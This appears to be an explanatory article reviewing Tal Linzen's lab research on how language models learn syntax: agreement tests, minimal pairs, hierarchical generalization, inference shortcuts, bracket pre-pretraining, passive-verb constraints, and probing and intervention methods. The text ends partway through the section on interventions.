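# Tal Linzen's NYU lab: syntactic knowledge and generalization in language models

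## The lab and its test of subject-verb agreement

Tal Linzen is a linguist and cognitive scientist who studies what neural networks learn about grammar and how they handle language compared with people. He is a research scientist at Google and an associate professor of linguistics and data science at New York University (NYU), where he directs the Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab. Its members study the mental representations that make up our knowledge of language, and look for ways to build computer systems that learn language as efficiently as humans do. They use computational models and experiments on people.

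Linzen carried out the first of the studies below in Paris, then worked in the cognitive science department at Johns Hopkins University before moving to NYU. He has been at Google since 2021. His Google Research staff profile, *Tal Linzen*, lists his focus as evaluating and analyzing language models with methods from cognitive science and linguistics. Linzen writes that at both Google and NYU he also works on post-training (the further training that turns a next-word predictor into a usable assistant), evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). The 2026 papers on his publication list cover topics ranging from readers' eye movements to whether language models can introspect.

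### Why agreement is a test of grammar

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting the next word. When Linzen began this work, the standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. Current models use the Transformer, a 2017 design that can access all earlier words directly. Neither design has built-in rules of grammar, so a model has to learn any grammar from text.

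Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, is a poor guide to how much syntax the model has learned. It measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on, and lower is better. But most sentences are simple and most words can be predicted from their neighbors, so a model can score well mainly by relying on common phrases and meaning, as Marvin and Linzen (2018) pointed out in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. They cited a comparison by Ke Tran and colleagues in which an early Transformer had slightly better perplexity than an LSTM but made three times as many errors on hard cases of agreement.

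Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches the number of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Other words can come between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the noun nearest the verb is the singular "cabinet". Linguists call such a noun an attractor because people sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with it. A rule of agreeing with the last noun works most of the time but fails when that noun is an attractor. Getting the verb right every time requires using the structure of the sentence to identify the subject, which can be any number of words away from the verb.

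The test itself is simple. Give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and look up the probabilities of two possible next words. The model passes if

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test doesn't require asking the model about grammar, and it doesn't matter if a third word is more probable than either verb.

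### The 2016 result

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took about 1.35 million items from Wikipedia by finding present-tense verbs and keeping the words before them. They set aside 90% of the items for testing so that they would have enough hard sentences, which are rare.

Most of their experiments trained a small LSTM, with 50 units, directly to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, which is an easier task than a language model's. It got 0.83% of the items wrong, but a version that received only the common nouns of each sentence got just 4.2% wrong. Around 95% of agreement in ordinary text can be predicted without syntax, so the overall score is nearly useless as a measure of syntactic knowledge, and sentences with attractors are more informative. With four attractors between subject and verb,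 the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%. The noun-only versions reached as much as 84%, far worse than guessing, so the full network was evidently using more than the sequence of nouns. It relied heavily on small grammatical words, though. When a relative clause containing an attractor opened with a word like "that", the network's error rate was 9.9%, compared with 25% when the sentence left the word out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

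Then Linzen and colleagues trained the same kind of network as an ordinary language model, without telling it that verbs mattered. Errors went up eightfold, to 6.78%, and on the sentences with the most attractors the model did worse than chance. They noted that this might be because a 50-unit network that has to predict any of 10,000 words has little capacity to spare for agreement. So they ran the test on a language model from Google with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained on a billion words and among the best of its day. A single attractor raised its error rate to 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences.

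Linzen and colleagues reasoned roughly that the LSTM design could learn agreement, since it had done so under direct instruction, but that a vastly larger network and far more text had barely helped the language model, so the problem was the training signal. They concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach dependencies of this kind and had to be supplemented with explicit grammatical training. The weak step is treating a single Google model as the best that next-word prediction could do.

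### Nonsense sentences and a revised conclusion

Linzen helped to overturn that step within two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski, Linzen and colleagues trained LSTMs only on next-word prediction but tuned them much more carefully. For each of four languages, they trained 68 variants on 90 million words from Wikipedia and kept the five with the lowest perplexity.

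They also made it harder for a model to pass the test by accident. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model might get the plural verb right because it knows that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, rather than because it knows the grammar. To prevent this, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type, producing strings like "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Here "finds" has to match "stays" in number, and the model can't use meaning to work that out.

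The LSTMs chose correctly 81.0% of the time on the original English sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense versions. They scored higher in the other languages, with 92.1% and 85.5% in Italian, 94.7% and 80.8% in Hebrew, and 96.1% and 88.8% in Russian. Italian speakers scored 94.5% and 88.4% on the same test, less than three points above the networks. A conventional 5-gram model, which works from counts of word sequences up to five words long, scored 43.4% on the English nonsense sentences. The pattern across all four languages is stronger evidence than the English figures alone, which deserve some caution because they rest on 41 original sentences of two types and because many English words, like "need", can be a noun or a verb.

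Gulordava and colleagues ran their English model on the 2016 test sentences, which allowed a direct comparison with the earlier models. Its layers had at most 650 units, compared with 8,192 in Google's, and it had learned from less than a tenth as much text. It still beat the Google model by a wide margin and came close to the network that Linzen had trained explicitly on verb number. So a model could learn a good deal about agreement from next-word prediction after all. They attributed the difference to careful tuning but could not say which changes mattered.

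### From corpus sentences to minimal pairs

Marvin and Linzen built their own test sentences instead of taking them from a corpus, where difficult sentences are scarce and a sentence's meaning can hint at the right answer. Software that labels sentence structure also makes more mistakes as sentences get more complex. They used templates to generate about 350,000 minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible. For example, filling in the template "the" + singular noun + verb in every possible way gives "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", along with hundreds of other pairs. Most of the pairs test agreement. The rest test reflexive pronouns such as "himself" or negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" and "any" that generally need a negation before them. The method became known as targeted syntactic evaluation.

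They also changed the scoring. The 2016 test compared two candidate words at one point in the sentence. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of the two complete sentences, where a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

An LSTM language model got 94% of the simple agreement pairs right. Its accuracy fell to 57% when a phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The farmer near the parents smiles". Across an object relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims", it scored 50%, while people recruited online scored 85%. The model's errors on these sentences followed a pattern. It was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular, but 18% of the time when a plural subject was followed by a singular attractor (a noun between the subject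 and the verb). The attractor influenced the model's choice of verb, and the model also favored singular forms in general.

Accuracy also varied with the verb. Even on the simplest sentences, the LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". A network that had learned a fully abstract rule would be equally accurate with every verb.

### What went wrong with "ever"

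Scoring whole sentences let Marvin and Linzen test pairs in which grammaticality depends on two separate words, such as "No students have ever lived here" and the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here". The LSTM scored 40% on these pairs, which is worse than chance. The reason has more to do with the measure than with the model.

In logarithms, the product above becomes a sum, with one term per word. For "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", every term before the verb is identical, so those terms cancel and the comparison comes down to the verb. The "ever" pairs differ from the first word on, and the gap between the two sentences has three parts:

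- how probable "No students have" is as an opening, compared with "Most students have";
- how probable "ever" is after each opening;
- how probable "lived here" is after all that.

The rule about "ever" concerns the second part. Suppose "Most students have" is twenty times as probable an opening as "No students have", and "ever" is ten times as probable after "No students have" as after "Most students have" (both figures are invented for illustration). If the last part is equal, the ungrammatical sentence is still twice as probable, even though the model correctly favors "ever" after "No students have". Marvin and Linzen found signs of this in their LSTM, which gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but not by enough to outweigh the differences at other words. Their 5-gram model scored 6% on these pairs, apparently because "no students" is a rarer phrase than "most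 students". It scored 60% on longer "ever" pairs, also for reasons that had little to do with grammar. Marvin and Linzen counted the "ever" pairs among the less successful parts of the test.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) have since described the problem in general terms in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* In their analysis, a sentence's probability reflects both how likely anyone is to want to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. A good model may assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about a Cordelia. Comparing probabilities is therefore a fair test of grammar only when the two sentences carry nearly the same message. This is true of "The author laughs" and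 "The author laugh", but not of a sentence about no students and one about most students.

### Hand-picked verbs, word frequency and length

Agreement pairs avoid that problem but have another, because researchers choose the verbs by hand and choose only a few. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, imagine a model that gives "are" more probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", but also gives "exists" more than "exist". The model scores 100% if tested only on "be" and 50% if tested on both verbs. If 70% of its probability falls on the two correct forms combined, it will write a correct verb 70% of the time. Whether a model can inflect any given verb correctly is therefore a separate question from whether the verbs it would actually produce are correct.

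To tell them apart, Newman and colleagues reran the Marvin and Linzen templates with a far longer list of verbs. One of the models they tested was the largest version of GPT-2, a Transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. The table shows its scores beside those Marvin and Linzen reported for their LSTM and for people. The GPT-2 scores are based on comparing only the verb forms.

| Words between subject and verb | LSTM | People | GPT-2, original verbs | GPT-2, 1,265 verbs |
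|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% | 100% | 86% |
| Prepositional phrase | 57% | 85% | 96% | 76% |
| Subject relative clause | 56% | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| Object relative clause | 50% | 85% | 99% | 89% |

On the original verbs, the first generation of large Transformers nearly solved the sentences on which an LSTM had scored only 50%. The scores in the last column are lower. Part of the drop in the first row may be unfair to GPT-2, because "The officer experience" can begin a sensible sentence about an experience. That doesn't explain why the score also fell when a clause separated the subject from the verb, by 20 points across a subject relative clause and by ten across an object relative clause. Across the models they tested, Newman and colleagues found drops of up to 40% on verbs to which a model gave low probability in context. The results were much better when verbs were weighted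 by how likely the models were to write them. In the object relative clause sentences, 95% of GPT-2's probability on the listed verbs went to correct forms. The objection holds against the claim that these models had a rule they could apply to any verb, but it has little force against the claim that they usually wrote grammatical sentences.

Language models make more agreement errors with rare verbs, and in 2021 Jason Wei, Linzen and two co-authors tested why in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained copies of BERT, a Transformer from Google, from scratch and controlled which words occurred in the training text and how often. BERT often got agreement right for subject-verb pairs that were not in its training text, which suggests that it had learned a rule. But its accuracy also depended on how common a verb form was, both overall and relative to the verb's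 other form. They interpreted this to mean that BERT generally applies the rule, but makes errors when one form is much more common than the other or when a word appeared too rarely in training for the model to tell singular from plural.

Frequency and length cause worse trouble when there is no matched partner to compare a sentence with. Every added word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so long sentences score low however well-formed they are, and so do sentences with rare words. Human judgments of how acceptable a sentence sounds are largely immune to both. Researchers had been correcting for this with a fixed formula, (p − u)/ℓ, where p is the log probability of the sentence, u the log probability it would have from the frequencies of its words alone, and ℓ its length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, a study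 with Linzen as co-author, replaced it with

(p − βu + γ)/ℓ

and fitted β and γ separately for each model, using people's ratings of 1,450 English sentences. The new formula raised the correlation with human ratings by as much as 0.17. In every model β came out below 1, so the old formula had been overcorrecting for frequency, and it tended to be smaller in larger models, which are better at predicting rare words from context. Minimal pairs can avoid the need for any such formula, as Tjuatja and colleagues note, because whoever builds the pairs can match them for length and frequency in advance. The templates of 2018 managed the first and only partly the second.

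### Current models

Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) revisited the "ever" problem in *BLiMPPI*, with 12,866 minimal pairs for polarity items in 33 languages. They started from natural sentences and, in most cases, removed or swapped the word that makes the item grammatical, so that "She does not drink milk anymore" becomes "She drinks milk anymore". They then tested twelve multilingual open-weight models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

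All twelve models scored above 98% on English, where a 5-gram model scored 62.3%. The average over the 33 languages was 92.0%, with Icelandic lowest at under 78%, and the best model, Gemma-3-27B, reached 97.9%. Agreement is easier than polarity items for most models. On the languages and models that allow a comparison, the average was 94.4% for agreement and 89.7% for polarity items, though the difference almost disappeared for the strongest models. Scores are lower on broader collections of English pairs, which cover many other constructions and include deliberately implausible sentences. Hu and colleagues report about 80% on these for GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B.

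Of the factors Güven and colleagues examined, the best predictor of a model's errors was whether the 5-gram model also made an error. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on pairs the 5-gram model got right and 87.7% on pairs it got wrong. Some of the success on these tests therefore comes from items that short word sequences are enough to solve, and a benchmark score is hard to interpret without a 5-gram score beside it. But 87.7% is far above chance for pairs where short word sequences point to the wrong answer, and the gap narrows as models grow, from 13.1 points in the smallest Gemma model to 2.8 in the largest.

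## Which rule a network learns when its training data fit several

A network can score well on agreement without having learned the rule that people use, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The standard illustration is the English yes/no question, where "The dog has slept" becomes "Has the dog slept?" Simple sentences like this one fit two rules. A hierarchical rule, based on grammatical structure, moves the main clause's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "has" or "can") to the front. A linear rule, based only on word order, moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

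The rules produce different questions from "The dog that can bark has slept", where a relative clause puts another auxiliary before the main one. The hierarchical rule produces "Has the dog that can bark slept?", while the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that bark has slept?"

Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear the questions that would show which rule is right, yet all of them end up with the hierarchical rule, so they must have an innate preference for rules based on structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Critics have replied that children do hear such questions, or that something more general, such as a preference for simple grammars, would be enough. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another when its training data fit both. For example, a person who sees a blue triangle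 and hears that it is a "blick" could take the word to mean "triangle" or "blue thing", since both fit the data. Researchers can control everything a network is trained on, which they can't do with what a child hears.

### Training on ambiguous examples

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to either repeat a sentence or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 75 words. Sentences with a relative clause on the subject appeared in training only with the instruction to repeat, so every question the networks saw fitted both rules. The researchers then tested the networks on turning this kind of sentence into a question.

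The networks garbled much of their test output, so the main measure was the first word alone. When turning "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, starting with "do" follows the hierarchical rule and starting with "don't" follows the linear rule. Most network designs began with one of these two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a low score reflects the linear rule rather than general confusion.

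McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points. The median LSTM followed the hierarchical rule in 1% to 5% of cases, depending on its type of attention (a mechanism that lets a network look back at individual input words). The GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, reached 78% with one type of attention and 17% with another. Part of the difference came from the GRU keeping its internal values between −1 and 1. The LSTM has a memory with no such limit, which makes it easier to count positions, and counting positions helps with a linear rule. When the researchers added the limit to the LSTM, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Scores also varied by chance, with copies of one simple recurrent design ranging from 17% to 90%.

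High scores on questions might reflect something peculiar to questions, so the researchers added a task in which the network had to put a past-tense sentence into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with the subject, but a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will produce "swim". The training examples again fitted both rules. On test sentences like this one, every network that processed sentences word by word scored 5% or less, including those that had done well on questions.

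The exception was a network that combined words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, following a grammatical tree that the researchers supplied for each sentence. To test whether the tree-shaped computation or the information in the trees made the difference, they also tried tree-shaped networks with uninformative trees, which always branched to the right, and an ordinary GRU that received the correct tree as brackets in the text.

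| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 1% | 4% |
| Word by word, with brackets marking the correct tree | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, uninformative trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The tree-shaped network learned the linear rule for questions perfectly when the training data clearly supported it, so its structure did not force it to generalize hierarchically. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require syntactic structure in the learner itself, at least when it learns from text alone. The text-only condition matters because children also hear intonation and see what people are talking about. The networks had also been trained only on a toy language with a 75-word vocabulary.

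### What pretraining changes

Two years later, pretrained models gave the opposite result. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) ran the question test on T5 and BART, Transformers pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, and on their multilingual versions. They trained the models further on 100,000 examples, about half of them transformations that fitted both rules and the rest simple repetitions. In a second task, the models turned active sentences into passives. The linear rule for this task moves the second noun phrase to the front, which wrongly turns "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" into "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses".

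On English questions, T5 moved the correct auxiliary 87% of the time, BART 96%, multilingual T5 99% and multilingual BART 59%. An LSTM and a small Transformer, both trained from scratch, did so 11% and 7% of the time. On English passives, the pretrained models scored between 80% and 100%, and the networks trained from scratch scored 5% or less. The pretrained models also did well in German. Versions with the same design that started from random weights learned linear rules, so the preference for hierarchical rules came from the pretraining text, not the size or layout of the network.

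This undercuts the idea that a learner needs built-in tree structure, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's argument, because ordinary text may well contain questions that show which rule is correct, and nobody had filtered them out. The models were also trained on far more words than any child hears.

In *How to Plant Trees in Language Models*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that a network's depth mattered more than its width for acquiring a hierarchical bias during pretraining. Speech addressed to children produced this bias with about a tenth as much data as Wikipedia or web text, which suggests that simpler language makes structure easier to find.

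However, child-directed speech alone has not been enough for networks to learn the hierarchical rule. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Aditya Yedetore, Linzen and two co-authors trained LSTMs and Transformers on transcripts of speech to children, in roughly the amount a child hears. The networks predicted the transcripts well, but their handling of yes/no questions fitted the linear rule better than the hierarchical one. A 2025 paper by Francesca Padovani and colleagues reports in its title that such language "does not consistently boost syntax learning". The evidence so far supports Mueller and Linzen's comparison between kinds of text in their particular set-up, but not the stronger claim that a standard network would learn English questions from what a child hears.

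### Unstable outcomes

Later work has made it harder to attribute a single bias to a model design. Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis varied the training data in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, which appeared in 2025 as *Data drives unstable hierarchical generalization in LMs*. Sentences with clauses nested in the middle pushed models toward the hierarchical rule. With intermediate mixtures of data, however, models that differed only in their random starting point learned different rules, and some alternated between rules during training.

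Something similar happens in models that infer a tree for each sentence instead of being given one. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared three such designs and found that each induced noticeably different structures when they retrained it on the same data. Building in a preference for trees therefore doesn't determine which trees a network will use.

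If a model learns a hierarchical rule in one language, it could carry the rule over to another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this with subject-verb agreement in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*. They trained small Transformers on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on 50 million tokens of English from which they had removed sentences that distinguish the two rules, such as those with a noun between subject and verb. In one condition, such sentences made up half of the first corpus, and in the other, the first corpus had none.

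With English as the first language, the informative sentences raised accuracy on English agreement from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 points with German as the first language, 1.0 with Russian and 0.5 with Japanese. On a smaller test built from natural sentences, only the English gain was clear, and the German effect was negative.

In the most informative condition, both languages were English, but every word got a new identity in the second corpus, so the model could not recognize "the" as the same word. The gain shrank to 0.8 points even though the grammar was identical. Sharing just 1,000 tokens brought it back up to 5.8. The models' knowledge of agreement was tied to particular words. Yamaguchi and colleagues used only small models and froze most of the network during the second stage, so larger models that keep learning throughout might transfer more.

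### The same failure in inference

Shortcuts of this kind are not limited to artificial grammars. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models which did well on the usual test sets were relying on how much the two sentences looked alike. Their *Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduced HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which three such shortcuts fail:

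- Lexical overlap: assume that a sentence follows if all its words occur in the other one. "The doctor was paid by the actor" then wrongly implies "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: assume that any unbroken stretch of a sentence follows from it. "The doctor near the actor danced" then implies "The actor danced".
- Constituent: assume that any complete phrase or clause follows. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" then implies "The artist slept".

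The models, including BERT, had learned the task from MNLI, a large standard dataset in which these shortcuts usually give the right answer. They performed very poorly on examples where the shortcuts fail.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same MNLI data. The copies scored almost the same on MNLI's own test sentences, between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". An evaluation that resembles the training data can therefore miss large differences in how models generalize, though BERT dates from 2018 and these figures don't show how current models would score.

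Linzen turned this into a general argument in *How can we accelerate progress towards human-like linguistic generalization?* (2020). The field's usual procedure was to pretrain a model on any amount of text, train it further on examples of a task, and test it on more examples from the same source. Linzen objected that a flexible network with weak biases can do well on such a test by learning statistical quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the task. The procedure also doesn't account for the amount of pretraining text, so a model that needs far less data gets no credit for it. People learn from several orders of magnitude less language and apply what they learn consistently to new situations. Linzen wanted tests that reward both abilities, including comparisons between models pretrained on the same corpus of modest size, an idea that also underlies the BabyLM Challenge.

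### Training first on formal languages

A network can learn from less text if it is given a useful bias before it sees any. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, a study from Linzen's lab, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) provided such a bias through "pre-pretraining", a short period of training on strings of brackets before ordinary pretraining on English. Earlier researchers had found that only some artificial languages help with this. Hu, Petty and colleagues proposed that a good one should contain hierarchical dependencies like those of natural language, and that a Transformer should be able to learn it in a way that carries over to longer strings.

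They tested four languages, chosen to satisfy different combinations of these conditions.

| Language | Example | Hierarchical | Reliably learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket type, nested | ((())) | Yes | Yes |
| Many bracket types, nested | ([{}]) | Yes | No |
| Many bracket types, free to cross | ([{])} | Yes | Yes |
| Copying | 123123 | No | No |

The "learnable" column depends on a theoretical result about C-RASP, a restricted programming language. For any language that a C-RASP program can define, some Transformer can recognize it, and earlier work suggests that Transformers trained on such languages tend to cope with longer strings. Counting is enough for a single bracket type. At each position i, let

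depth(i) = (opening brackets up to i) − (closing brackets up to i).

A string is well formed if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. When brackets of different types may cross, one such count per type is enough. But when many types must nest properly, a program has to match each closing bracket to its opening bracket. This requires comparing two positions, which C-RASP can't do.

The main experiments used a Transformer with 160 million parameters and about 665 million tokens of web text. The crossing brackets worked best and needed only 500 training steps, or about 30 million tokens. Nested brackets of many types came second and needed about twice as many steps. Copying didn't help at any length, and random strings made the model worse at predicting English. Beyond a certain point, further training on brackets did harm. All four formal languages improved the model's scores on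 a broad collection of English minimal pairs, while an equally long warm-up on extra English did not.

The team then repeated the best condition with a billion-parameter model. The model trained with brackets predicted English as well after 1.10 billion tokens as the model without them did after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

To find out what carried over from the bracket task to English, the researchers kept only the half of the network's attention heads (the components through which a Transformer consults earlier words) that mattered most for the bracket task. After training on English, the model worked much better with these heads than with an equal number chosen at random. It still did worse than the full network, so it also relied on other heads for English. Control strings that imitated the short-range statistics of the bracket strings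 without obeying the rule helped less than the bracket strings did.

The evidence for hierarchy is weaker than the evidence for the saving in data. In the language that worked best, brackets of different types cross freely, so much of the training is in tracking open dependencies over a distance rather than nesting one inside another. Performance also fell on some of the individual grammar tests. The study didn't test which rule the model would adopt from ambiguous examples, so it shows faster learning and better average scores on minimal pairs, but not the kind of preference for hierarchical rules that the question test measures.

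Besides the 2021 work on word frequency and agreement in BERT, two studies with Google colleagues look at other influences on generalization. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jackson Petty, Linzen and colleagues compared deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones of the same size. The deeper networks were better at combining familiar words in new ways, but the benefit of extra layers soon diminished. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2025), by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, varied the share of computer code in the training data. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, such as translating sentences into logical formulas, but it could hurt performance on tasks that depend on syntax or word forms. Code has many nested brackets, so the bracket result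 doesn't extend to every kind of formal text.

### How models learn which verbs resist the passive

A learner has to discover a general rule's exceptions as well as the rule itself. Most English verbs that take an object can be made passive, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is unacceptable. Never having heard "lasted" used this way isn't enough to explain why speakers reject it, because they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which hardly anyone has heard either. The exceptions can't be wholly innate, since they differ between languages. Kinyarwanda, unlike English, allows a passive of "have".

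Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tested two explanations of how learners work out which verbs can be passive. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, learners who often see a verb in the active but almost never in the passive conclude that its passive is ungrammatical. According to the affectedness hypothesis, learners rely on meaning, and a verb can be passive when the action changes the thing it is done to, as dropping a cup does and lasting an hour does not. Frequency and meaning go together in real English, so researchers can't separate their effects by observing people, but they can by changing a model's training data.

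Leong and Linzen asked English speakers to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100, and called the difference between the two ratings the passive drop. It averaged 61.9 points for verbs of duration such as "last", against 8.9 for ordinary action verbs such as "hit". Verbs like "emit", which linguists had listed as exceptions, dropped by only 8.4. Leong and Linzen then trained five copies of a small GPT-2 model on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker hears by adolescence, and computed the same drop from the log probabilities of the sentences. Across verbs, the models' drops correlated with people's at 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a model based on counts of three-word sequences. But on an older and noisier set of ratings covering 475 verbs, the GPT-2 models' correlation was only 0.42.

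To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen deleted most of the passive sentences containing verbs that passivize easily, then retrained the models from scratch. "Drop", for example, originally occurred in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences, and they kept 3,253 and 18 to match the ratio for "last". Across twelve such pairs of verbs, the altered verb's passive drop always increased, by 2 to 4 points of log probability, while other verbs' passive drops stayed the same. But it generally remained well below the passive drop of the verb whose ratio it had been given, so the ratio was not the only clue the models used.

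The affectedness test went in the other direction. It put verbs that resist the passive into active sentences written for action verbs. In one altered training sentence, for example, a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. The number of active sentences for each verb stayed the same. Passive drops fell by an average of 1.25 points when the researchers replaced 30% of a verb's active sentences that had an object, and by 2.53 points when they replaced 70%, though a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two. "Cost" and "resemble" changed consistently, but "last" did not, perhaps because most of its uses have no object and so were not replaced.

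In a final experiment, the researchers added an invented verb to the corpus, always in the active voice, in up to 2,000 sentences written by GPT-4o. The sentences described either events that strongly affect something, such as a robbery, or situations that don't, such as one property bordering another. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts. The drop was also larger for the verb in the high-affectedness sentences, the opposite of what the affectedness hypothesis predicts, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

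Leong and Linzen count this as support for both hypotheses, but the result for affectedness contradicts their own prediction. It may not be strong evidence against affectedness either, because they tested each version of the verb on its own kind of sentence, and the two sets of sentences could differ in other ways. In the models, then, only the transplanted verbs support affectedness, while two experiments support entrenchment. Competition from near-equivalents might explain the part of the gap that entrenchment doesn't. A learner who keeps hearing "Two hours were required for the meeting" where "by the meeting" would have been possible may conclude that "by" is wrong. Nobody has yet tested this by removing those sentences from a corpus.

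## Evidence from inside the network, and Linzen's views on understanding

Retraining a model on altered text, as Leong and Linzen did with passives, can show what the model learns from, but researchers have to look at the trained network's internal states to see how it produces the right verb. As a Transformer processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every word. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector, and a single number usually has no obvious meaning.

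### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from these vectors. To build one that predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, researchers run a few thousand sentences through the model, save the vector at each subject, label it singular or plural, and fit the classifier to the labels. Then they test it on new sentences. A linear probe gives each of the 768 numbers in a vector a weight and classifies the subject as plural if the weighted sum is above zero. If its predictions are accurate, the vectors contain the subject's grammatical number in a form that is easy to extract.

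A probe's success doesn't mean the network uses the information. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for caution in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples, rather than finding something the network had already computed. Its success is also only a correlation, since the information could be in the vector without any later layer using it.

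### Flipping the number of a subject

An intervention tests for use by changing the vector. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its weights to length 1. This gives a direction w, with plural subjects on one side and singular subjects on the other.
2. Take the vector h at the subject of "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". The product w·h measures how far h lies toward the plural side, so here it should be negative.
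3. Replace h with h′ = h − 2(w·h)w.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the model now prefers "are" to "is".

Subtracting (w·h)w once would put the vector at zero along w, neither singular nor plural. Subtracting it twice puts the vector equally far from zero on the other side, because w·h′ = w·h − 2(w·h) = −(w·h). The part of the vector at right angles to w doesn't change. In two dimensions, for example, w = (1, 0) and h = (−3, 4) would give h′ = (3, 4).

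If the network relies on w, it should go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. A drop to 50% accuracy would mean the edit destroyed the information without reversing it. No change would be the hardest result to interpret, because the network might not use number at that point or might encode it in a way the probe missed.

In practice one direction is rarely enough, so researchers find the first, erase it from the vectors, train a second probe on what is left, and repeat these steps until they have several directions.

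### Early results in BERT and GPT-2

Linzen co-wrote three early studies of this kind. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. BERT predicts a blanked-out word from the words on both sides. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank is outside the relative clause, so the verb should agree with "skater". If the model treated the blank as inside the clause, the verb would agree with "officers". The researchers found eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them, and pushed the blank's vector toward "inside".

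The probability of the wrong verb, initially about 8%, rose by up to 14 percentage points. It did not change significantly in sentences without an attractor or without a relative clause, and edits along random directions produced no interpretable pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected other types, but less, so BERT's encoding of these clauses is partly shared across types. The probes detected clause boundaries well at every layer, but only edits to the middle layers changed the verb in the way English grammar predicts, so a probe's accuracy was not a reliable way to tell which layers mattered for agreement.

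Finlayson and colleagues studied individual neurons, mainly in GPT-2. They changed the subject of a sentence from singular to plural or the reverse, and recorded each neuron's value. Then they restored the original sentence, set one neuron to its value from the changed sentence, and measured how much the probabilities of the two verb forms shifted. They found two mechanisms for agreement in GPT-2, one of which was active only when the verb came right after the subject. Sentences with similar structures relied on similar sets of neurons.

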